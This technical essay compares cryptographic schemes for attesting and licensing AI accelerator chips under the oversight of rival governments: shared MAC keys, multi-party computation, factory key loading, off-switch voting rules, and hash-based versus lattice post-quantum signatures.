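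The number of keys grows quickly with the number of governments. If any *t* of *n* governments, but no fewer, should be able to check a tag, every group of *t* − 1 must lack at least one key, so the chip needs C(*n*, *t* − 1) keys, one for each such group. A two-of-three scheme needs three keys. A five-of-nine scheme needs 126, of which each government holds 70. That is still practical, since the keys fill only about 4 kilobytes and the chip computes 126 short tags per report. An 11-of-21 scheme would need 352,716 keys, or about 11 megabytes in every chip. Shamir's paper opens with the same problem, using the example of a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. It needs 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

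A scheme needs far fewer keys if the number of governments that can always check a tag is larger than the number that might be able to forge one. For example, nine governments could form three blocs of three, each with its own key. Any seven governments include a member of every bloc, so together they can check a tag. No two governments can forge one. Three can do so only if they come from different blocs, and such governments may be the least likely to conspire. A strict seven-of-nine rule, under which no six governments could forge a tag, would need 84 keys. *Shared generation of pseudo-random functions* (2004) gives limits on how few keys such schemes can use and a fast method that comes reasonably close to the minimum.

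### Computing a tag while the key stays in pieces

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from secrets that none of them sees in full. With this method, the chip can have one ordinary key and return one ordinary tag, so only the governments' computers need to change.

A common method for three parties splits each secret bit *x* into three random pieces whose exclusive-or is *x*, and gives each government two of them. To combine two secret bits by exclusive-or, each government combines its own pieces and doesn't need to communicate. Multiplying *x* by *y* is harder, because it takes nine products:

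(*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₃)(*y*₁ ⊕ *y*₂ ⊕ *y*₃)

A government with the first two pieces of each bit can compute *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁. The other two governments can compute the remaining six products. Each government then disguises its result with random bits and sends it to a neighbor, so that each again has two of the three pieces. AES requires this communication only in the step that replaces each byte with another from a fixed table.

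Morita, Pohle and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, measured how many 16-byte AES blocks three computers could encrypt per second this way. Their fastest method overall gave these results:

| Network | Nobody deviates from the protocol | Protected if one party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, under 1 millisecond of delay | 729,822 | 48,924 |
| 50 megabits per second, 100 milliseconds of delay | 11,590 | 6,073 |

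Rival governments would need the protection against cheating, and their computers would probably be on different continents. If ten million chips reported daily and each check took ten AES operations, the governments would need about 1,160 operations per second, less than a fifth of the measured 6,073. The measurements are for AES-128 in large batches and exclude the work of preparing each key. AES-256 would be slower because it has 14 rounds instead of 10, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

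In January 2026, the same researchers announced a broader set of protocols in *Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026). They plan to submit them to NIST, which has invited proposals for cryptography that several parties carry out together. The protocols would cover HMAC and CMAC as well as AES, and the parties could generate a key jointly so that it never existed in one place. The code for HMAC and CMAC was unfinished at the time.

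The protocols tolerate one dishonest party out of three, so two governments that conspired could recover the key. They also stop if any party drops out, so China could block every check of its own chips by disconnecting its computer. It couldn't do this with the combined tag, because the United States and India together have all three keys.

### A separate key for each government

A chip could also hold a separate key for each government and attach one tag per key to every report. For nine governments, the keys would take up 288 bytes. India could forge a tag under its own key, but only India would accept it. Each government could check reports without another's help, and no other government could stop it.

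The drawback is that one government can accept a report that another rejects. If a chip's owner changes a single bit of India's tag as it leaves the data center, India will reject a report that the United States accepts, and each government may suspect the other of lying.

Computer scientists ran into this problem in systems designed to keep working when some servers or users behave maliciously. To save time, several of these systems had users authenticate each request with a list of MACs, one for each server. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues found in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* that a single faulty user sending carefully crafted requests could slow the well-known system PBFT from 61,710 requests per second to zero. In their own system, users sign their requests, so all the honest servers agree on whether each one is authentic. It handled 38,667 requests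 per second with or without the faulty user.

Governments can handle disagreement better than those servers could, because they have time to query the chip again. They could compare results every day and treat a report that fails any government's check as not yet delivered. Without this rule, a guilty owner could corrupt most of the tags on an incriminating report and leave too few governments able to confirm it. A government that kept claiming failures when no other government saw any would soon attract suspicion.

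To judge an accusation, the governments could count how many of them confirm the log behind it. If at most four of the nine would ever lie together, a log that five confirm must be genuine, because at least one of the five is honest. This gives the same protection against forgery as the five-of-nine combined tag, but uses nine keys instead of 126.

Nuclear inspectors already share equipment on similar terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the European Union, jointly use seals and surveillance cameras at European plants. Under a 1992 partnership, they share much of the fieldwork, but each draws its own conclusions. This is only a partial precedent, because the two inspectorates are not rivals, and every EU country is also a member of the IAEA.

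### Challenges prepared in advance

In the last arrangement, a neutral body holds each chip's key and gives every government its own batch of challenges and session keys, much as a mobile operator supplies foreign networks with authentication vectors. A government could then forge answers only to its own challenges, but the neutral body could forge any chip's answer to any challenge.

The governments could replace the neutral body with a multi-party computation that reveals each session key only to the government that will use it. Preparing 1,000 challenges for each of 10,000 GPUs, at about five AES operations per challenge, would require 50 million operations, which would take a little over two hours at 6,073 operations per second. The governments could then work independently until the challenges ran out, but any of them could refuse to help prepare more.

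| Arrangement for three governments | Who could forge a report that fools another government | Who has to cooperate in a check | Keys in each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's pieces | Any two, or whoever runs the machine that assembles the key | Any two, plus the machine | 1 |
| Combined tag | Any two | Any two | 3 |
| Multi-party computation | Any two | All three | 1 |
| Separate keys | Nobody | Nobody else | 3 |
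| Prepared challenges from a neutral body | The neutral body | Nobody else, until the batch runs out | 1 |

For attestation among a few governments, separate keys look like the best choice. They require the least trust and the simplest software, and the disagreements they allow are inconvenient but not disastrous. Multi-party computation makes more sense if the chip already exists and has room for only one key.

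### Creating keys that the factory doesn't know

None of these arrangements works if someone copies the keys at the factory, and at least one of the companies that make and test the chips is likely to answer to one of the rival governments.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that rival blocs oversee production together, with someone from each major bloc on site at all times. Different organizations would make and test the security processors, and each processor would go to a randomly chosen test site. These measures would make it harder to tamper with the processors, but an overseer can't see whether a test machine is saving the keys that pass through it.

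The governments could create a master key in a joint ceremony. Each delegation would bring a secret random string, and an HSM would combine the strings by exclusive-or. As long as one delegation's string was random and stayed secret, the other delegations couldn't predict the master key, even if they all worked together. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, holds public ceremonies to use the private key that anchors that system's security. At least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must be present to operate the HSM there. But a ceremony protects only the master key, and the factory still has to put a derived key into each chip.

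The chip can combine the parts of the key itself. In the US government's Clipper chip, a 1990s design for encrypted phones that police could tap with a court order, two trustees each supplied a random string, and the chip combined the strings to make its key. Neither trustee alone knew the key, but anyone who recorded both strings as they entered the chip would have known it. A post-quantum key exchange could hide the strings, but the chip would then need the kind of public-key circuit that shared keys were meant to avoid.

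Separate keys make this problem easier. Each government's officials could take the chips into their own screened room and load their key from a module they brought. At ten seconds per chip, 100 stations running around the clock could load a key onto ten million chips in about 12 days. Each government would need its own stations, and every chip would have to go through each government's room before sale.

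A dishonest designer could still learn the keys if the chip generated them itself and gave one to each government. The designer could build a generator that encrypts the chip's serial number under a key only the designer knows. The output would pass every statistical test, and the designer could recompute it at any time.

A PUF is harder to rig in this way. Each government could read a different group of about 2,000 memory cells, and the chip would then blow a fuse to close that read path. For nine governments, this would take a little over 2 kilobytes of memory. However, the factory could read the pattern when it first switches the chip on, before any government does. Each government should therefore add its own random string and have the chip hash it together with the PUF's output, so that a thief would need both.

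A hidden circuit could still leak the keys later. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips, as do Aarne and Petrie. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips and inspectors sampled one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If imaging recognized an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 39%. Sampling three chips in every thousand would raise it to about 78%, but inspectors would then destroy 30,000 chips from a production run of ten million. Sampling works much better against a flaw in the shared design, since every chip would contain it. Sampling can't reveal that someone copied keys from unaltered chips.

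The rivals could instead avoid handing over their keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could make its own security processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. With shared keys, an American processor and a Chinese one could sit beside the same GPU, each with a key its own government had loaded at home. Simmons proposed something similar for test-ban sensors, with a separate signing device from each side. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, or one enclosure inside another, to stop the owner from moving the processors to a different GPU. Aarne and Petrie guess that the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

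### Licenses and the power to switch chips off

In licensing, the chip checks the license itself, so it can store a separate key for each government and run only if enough of the license's tags are valid. The governments don't need to combine keys or compute anything together, but they must agree on how many valid tags to require.

| Tags the chip requires | Governments needed to license a secret data center | Governments needed to switch chips off | Chance that chips stop by accident |
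|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.9% |

The last column assumes that each government independently has a 2% chance of being unable to issue licenses when they are due. With *n* governments, the numbers in the two middle columns always add up to *n* + 1, so any rule that makes it harder to license a secret data center also makes it easier to switch off a rival's data center.

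The published proposals use signatures, but their voting rules would work equally well with MACs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling a chip would require all of them to withhold one. This protects against abuse, but it would also let each state license its own secret data center.

Aarne and Petrie would require every approving state to sign any change to the rules that chips enforce, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Each version of the rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a chip without a current version would lock. One state could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the old one. But with three approvers, two could still join forces against the third. If a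 single signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep its own chips on the old ones.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. A state falling behind in AI could use it to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Another possibility is to let chips without current permission still do small-scale work, so that a veto would stop large training runs without disrupting hospitals or banks. They expect this fallback to be too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

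A government may also lose its key by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research couldn't count the votes in its own election because decryption required all three parts of the key and one of the three trustees had lost theirs. The association reran the election and changed the rule to require only two parts. ICANN had to postpone a key-signing ceremony in February 2020 because a safe wouldn't open.

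Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the licensing keys in several places. Shamir's method would let each government split its own key among its own agencies without giving a rival any part of it. Petrie leaves approval by several independent parties to future work.

Governments have sometimes let others share control of even more sensitive equipment. When Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963, a British officer and an American officer each had a key, and a launch required both keys. *Time* magazine reported in 1992 that Russia required two of three parties (the president, the defense minister and the defense ministry) to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. But Britain and the United States were allies, and the Russian parties all belonged to one government. No two rivals appear to have given each other a veto over equipment they both depended on.

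Fear of being locked out can also lead people to defeat a control. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies it. A government whose economy depended on licensed chips would have a similar reason to look for a way around the license check before it needed one.

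## Shared secrets compared with post-quantum signatures

Doubts about RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice-based signatures don't justify putting shared secrets in AI chips, because some other signatures rely only on a hash function. Someone may soon be able to forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and the December 2026 warnings support this concern. The lattice-based signatures due to replace them may also fail, a danger that is real but distant, while hash functions and ciphers such as AES will probably hold. The argument for shared secrets is that a chip that has to last ten years should therefore rely only on hash functions and ciphers, and that this requires sharing a secret with whoever checks its answers.

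### Lattice signatures and the November 2026 results

ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature, relies on equations that would be easy to solve if they didn't contain small errors. The public key describes a large table of numbers *A* and a list *t* = *As* + *e*, where the private lists *s* and *e* contain only small numbers. Finding *s* amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid with many dimensions. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, the table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. To save space and time, ML-DSA builds the table from 16 polynomials with 256 coefficients each, so the same 4,096 numbers recur in it in a fixed pattern.

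On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of pattern to solve some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The work grows like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the number of coefficients per polynomial. Cryptographers had expected something closer to 2ⁿ. For *n* = 256, 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶, while 256 raised to log₂ 256 is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. But 2⁶⁴ assumes a multiple of 1. If the multiple were 16, the work would be 2¹⁰²⁴, and the new method would be far slower than the old ones.

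The actual number of operations appears to be of that order or higher. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, studied the algorithm before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44 or the smallest version of ML-KEM, the companion standard for key exchange. The speedup appears only as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and add polynomials to increase security.

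CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make real keys easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that can replace a scheme quickly. It wants NIST to standardize a wider variety of public-key designs, including less efficient ones. NIST has picked a non-lattice backup called HQC, but it establishes encryption keys and can't produce signatures.

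Lattice cryptography faced other challenges in 2026. HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, dropped out of standardization after an AI-led attack in July, according to Keyfactor, which sells certificate-management software. Three days after that attack appeared, Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed a result that would have undermined nearly all lattice cryptography. Three researchers published a refutation in August and haven't withdrawn it. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

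Most experts still recommend ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run but still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, recommended ML-DSA-44 in October, and Tsai quotes him as writing after the NSA's advisory that ML-DSA was "doing fine". Ryan advises organizations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could cause more harm than the attack. ML-DSA seems a reasonable choice for a chip designed today, but limiting the chip to that one kind of signature until the late 2030s would be unwise.

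The year's attacks on ciphers were less serious. Keyfactor lists a new attack on a weakened version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the usual ten. The attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and a chip encrypting a billion messages a second would take more than a quadrillion years to encrypt that many.

### Signatures that need only a hash function

In 1979 Leslie Lamport described a signature built from a one-way function. To prepare for one signature, the signer picks two random secrets for each bit of a 256-bit hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and reveals the secret that matches each bit. If the hash begins 011, the signer reveals the secret for 0 from the first pair and the secrets for 1 from the next two. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published list. To sign a different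 message, a forger would have to work out an unrevealed secret from its published hash.

A Lamport key is safe to use only once. After four signatures, an attacker typically knows both secrets for all but about 32 of the 256 bits. The attacker could then find a message they can sign by trying about four billion messages.

The signature is also large, at 8 kilobytes. Later designs shorten it with hash chains. The signer hashes a secret 15 times in a row and publishes the last value. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals the ninth value, and anyone can hash it six more times to reach the published one. An attacker could hash it once and turn the 9 into a 10, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. To lower the checksum, the attacker would have to reverse at least one hash. These shorter signatures fail sooner than Lamport's if the signer reuses a key.

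Ralph Merkle found a way to sign many messages under one public key. The signer prepares thousands of one-time keys and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one in the smart-meter design. Only the tree's root has to be public. Each signature consists of a one-time signature and the hashes that link its key to the root.

Two standards, LMS and XMSS, work this way. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for a security block inside data-center chips, includes LMS. In Caliptra's version, a signature takes 1,620 bytes, including 1,252 for the one-time signature and 360 for the path to the root. The path contains 15 hashes of 24 bytes each, so one tree provides 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures. The public key takes 48 bytes.

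The signer has to keep a reliable record, called state, of which keys it has used. Restoring a signing server from yesterday's backup could make it reuse today's keys. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, needs no such record because it has so many keys that the signer can in effect pick one at random. The version with the shortest signatures, SLH-DSA-128s, stacks seven layers of trees, and keys in each layer sign the roots of the trees below. With 512 keys per tree, the bottom layer has 512⁷, or 2⁶³, positions, and the keys there remain secure after a few accidental reuses.

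All three schemes need only a sound hash function, and anyone with the public key can check their signatures. fprox points out in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that a break in lattice cryptography wouldn't affect SLH-DSA. If SHA-2 failed badly enough to break these signatures, HMAC with SHA-2 would also be in doubt, although a MAC based on AES might still be secure. Dobler (2026) reports in *Minisign 2 signiert mit dem Post-Quanten-Verfahren SLH-DSA* that Minisign, a tool for signing files, now uses SLH-DSA by default for new keys.

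### What each method costs

The figures below for hash-based methods assume a SHA-256 circuit of about 20,000 gates that processes a block of input in 65 clock cycles. The ML-DSA cycle counts and circuit size come from PQShield's *PQPlatform-SubSys* (2024), which describes a commercial design that also handles ML-KEM. Elliptic-curve circuits vary widely in size and speed.

| | HMAC with SHA-256 | ECDSA (curve P-384) | ML-DSA-44 | LMS (Caliptra's version) | SLH-DSA-128s |
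|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on | Hash function | Elliptic curves | Structured lattices | Hash function | Hash function |
| Tag or signature | 32 bytes | 96 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| Cycles to sign | About 300 | Around 1 million | 5.25 million | About 28,000, with the tree stored | About 140 million |
| Cycles to check | About 300 | Around 1 million | 270,000 | About 28,000 | About 140,000 |
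| Circuit size | About 20,000 gates | From about 9,000 gates, for checking only | About 320,000 gates | About 20,000 gates, plus control logic | About 20,000 gates, plus control logic |
| Secret at the verifier | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Convinces outsiders | No | Yes, until someone can forge it | Yes, until someone can forge it | Yes | Yes |
| State to manage | None | None | None | Record of used keys | None |

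An accelerator has ample room for one copy of any of these circuits. Petrie's off-switch is harder to fit, because it needs thousands. Ten thousand copies of the PQShield design would take up 16% of an H100's transistors, compared with about 1% for the hash circuits. (A circuit that only checked ML-DSA signatures would be smaller.)

### What Caliptra supports

According to Saarinen's *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks*, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop Caliptra, and data-center chips already contain its first version. The specification covers GPUs. A CHIPS Alliance roadmap (2025) shows that the 1.x versions introduced LMS and version 2.0 added ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA.

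Caliptra 2.1 checks two signatures before it runs new firmware, so an attacker has to forge both. One uses ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and the other uses either LMS, which is hash-based, or ML-DSA-87, which is lattice-based. The chip's attestation certificates carry ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 signatures, with no hash-based option. If attackers could break both elliptic-curve and structured-lattice signatures, a Caliptra chip whose maker had chosen LMS could still reject forged firmware, but attackers could forge its attestations.

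Bernstein (2026) argued in June for keeping elliptic-curve signatures alongside post-quantum ones, because flaws in new ML-DSA software would expose more keys than quantum computers would, even years after the first quantum attack. The December findings weaken that argument, although Valsorda thinks P-384 might be adequate for now. For a chip that must last a decade, pairing ML-DSA with a hash-based signature would be closer to CIRG's advice.

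Caliptra also contains an HMAC circuit, which CHIPS Alliance lists among its hardware blocks. A designer could probably add shared-key attestation by changing the firmware and loading a key, without designing a new circuit.

### Licensing with hash-based signatures

Hash-based signatures suit licensing, because the chip stores no secret and can check an LMS signature in about 0.06 milliseconds at 500 MHz.

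Bookkeeping is the main difficulty. If ten million chips each needed a license every month, a tree with 32,768 keys would run out of keys in under two and a half hours. The authority can avoid this by signing in batches. Every five minutes, it would collect about 1,200 requests, arrange the licenses in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Each chip would receive its license, the signature and the 11 hashes linking the two. The signature and hashes would total about 2.1 kilobytes. An LMS tree with 20 levels instead of 15 would then last almost ten years.

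The authority also can't back up an LMS key by copying it, because two copies might sign with the same one-time key. Thales, which sells HSMs, recommends creating LMS trees in several HSMs in different places. If one HSM were destroyed, the authority could switch to a tree in another, as long as the chips already recognized that tree's public key. Caliptra's firmware format has room for 32 LMS keys.

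SLH-DSA would remove the need to track which one-time keys have been used, and its larger signature hardly matters for a message that arrives once a month. But the NSA leaves SLH-DSA out of its algorithm suite and approves LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware. A license that had to comply with the suite might need ML-DSA-87.

A chip could also require both a valid signature and a valid MAC on each license. This would have the same advantages and risks as putting both kinds of block in Petrie's off-switch.

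### Attestation with frequent checks

A GPU that attests once a minute sends 1,440 reports a day. The HMAC tags for those reports take up 46 kilobytes, compared with 3.5 megabytes for ML-DSA-44 signatures and 11.3 megabytes for SLH-DSA-128s signatures. An LMS tree with 32,768 keys would run out after 23 days, and the chip would have to protect its record of used keys from its owner.

A MAC saves time, space and bookkeeping, but those savings may not matter in a data center. SLH-DSA signatures from 10,000 GPUs would use about 10 megabits per second, and each GPU's security processor would spend about 0.3 seconds of every minute signing. For ordinary checks of firmware or usage, avoiding a central database of secrets is worth that small overhead.

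Location checks benefit far more from shared secrets, because the verifier times the reply. If the verifier allows 280 milliseconds for an SLH-DSA signature, an owner who ran the signing circuit 10% faster would gain about 25 milliseconds. That is enough to hide 3,800 kilometers, more than the distance of about 2,600 kilometers between Singapore and Shenzhen. ML-DSA signing times vary, because the signer retries until it gets a signature that doesn't leak the key. An HMAC tag takes less than a microsecond to compute, so speeding it up could hide no more than about 100 meters.

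Signing can also leak the private key through the chip's power consumption. Saarinen describes ways to defeat the partial protection in Adams Bridge, Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit. Microsoft says Caliptra 2.1 uses a newer version of Adams Bridge with countermeasures. A MAC circuit needs protection too, but it can use AES, which designers have had far more practice protecting.

### A MAC every minute and a signature every day

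A designer can use a MAC for speed and a hash-based signature for evidence. A day could go like this:

1. Every minute, the verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report with an HMAC tag, which the verifier checks immediately.
2. The GPU stores a hash of each report, which takes up 46 kilobytes by the end of the day.
3. At midnight, the GPU combines the 1,440 hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root, the date and its serial number with SLH-DSA.
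4. The verifier rebuilds the root from the reports it received, checks the signature and keeps it.

Both sides should hash the exact bytes that the GPU sent. Valsorda gives the same advice for HMAC, because two programs may write the same data slightly differently.

The verifier can show an outsider the report from 3 p.m. by supplying the report, 11 hashes and the signature, a little over 8 kilobytes in all. The outsider needs only the GPU's public key to check them. The verifier could still forge a tag but not the midnight signature, so it could fabricate at most the current day's reports. If an owner withheld the signature after an incriminating day, the authority could refuse to renew the GPU's license until the signature arrived.

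The daily signature also limits the damage from a stolen key database. A thief who had a GPU's shared key but not the GPU could impersonate it only until midnight. A smuggler who had both could keep faking the GPU's location after that. A cheap computer in Singapore could use the stolen key to answer the timed check and forward the nonce to the GPU in Shenzhen. If both reported the same state, they would produce the same tag, and the GPU would sign a log that matched the verifier's. Location checks would therefore still depend on keeping the shared key secret.

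LMS would make the daily signature smaller, and 32,768 keys would last almost 90 years. But an owner who could roll back the GPU's record of used keys could make it sign two logs with the same key, then use the two signatures to forge a third. SLH-DSA needs no such record, so it is safer here. An owner with a laboratory could still attack it, because researchers showed in 2018 that a well-timed fault can make one of the inner one-time keys in this kind of scheme sign two different values. To guard against this, the GPU should compute each signature twice and release it only if the two copies match, which would take another 0.3 seconds a day.
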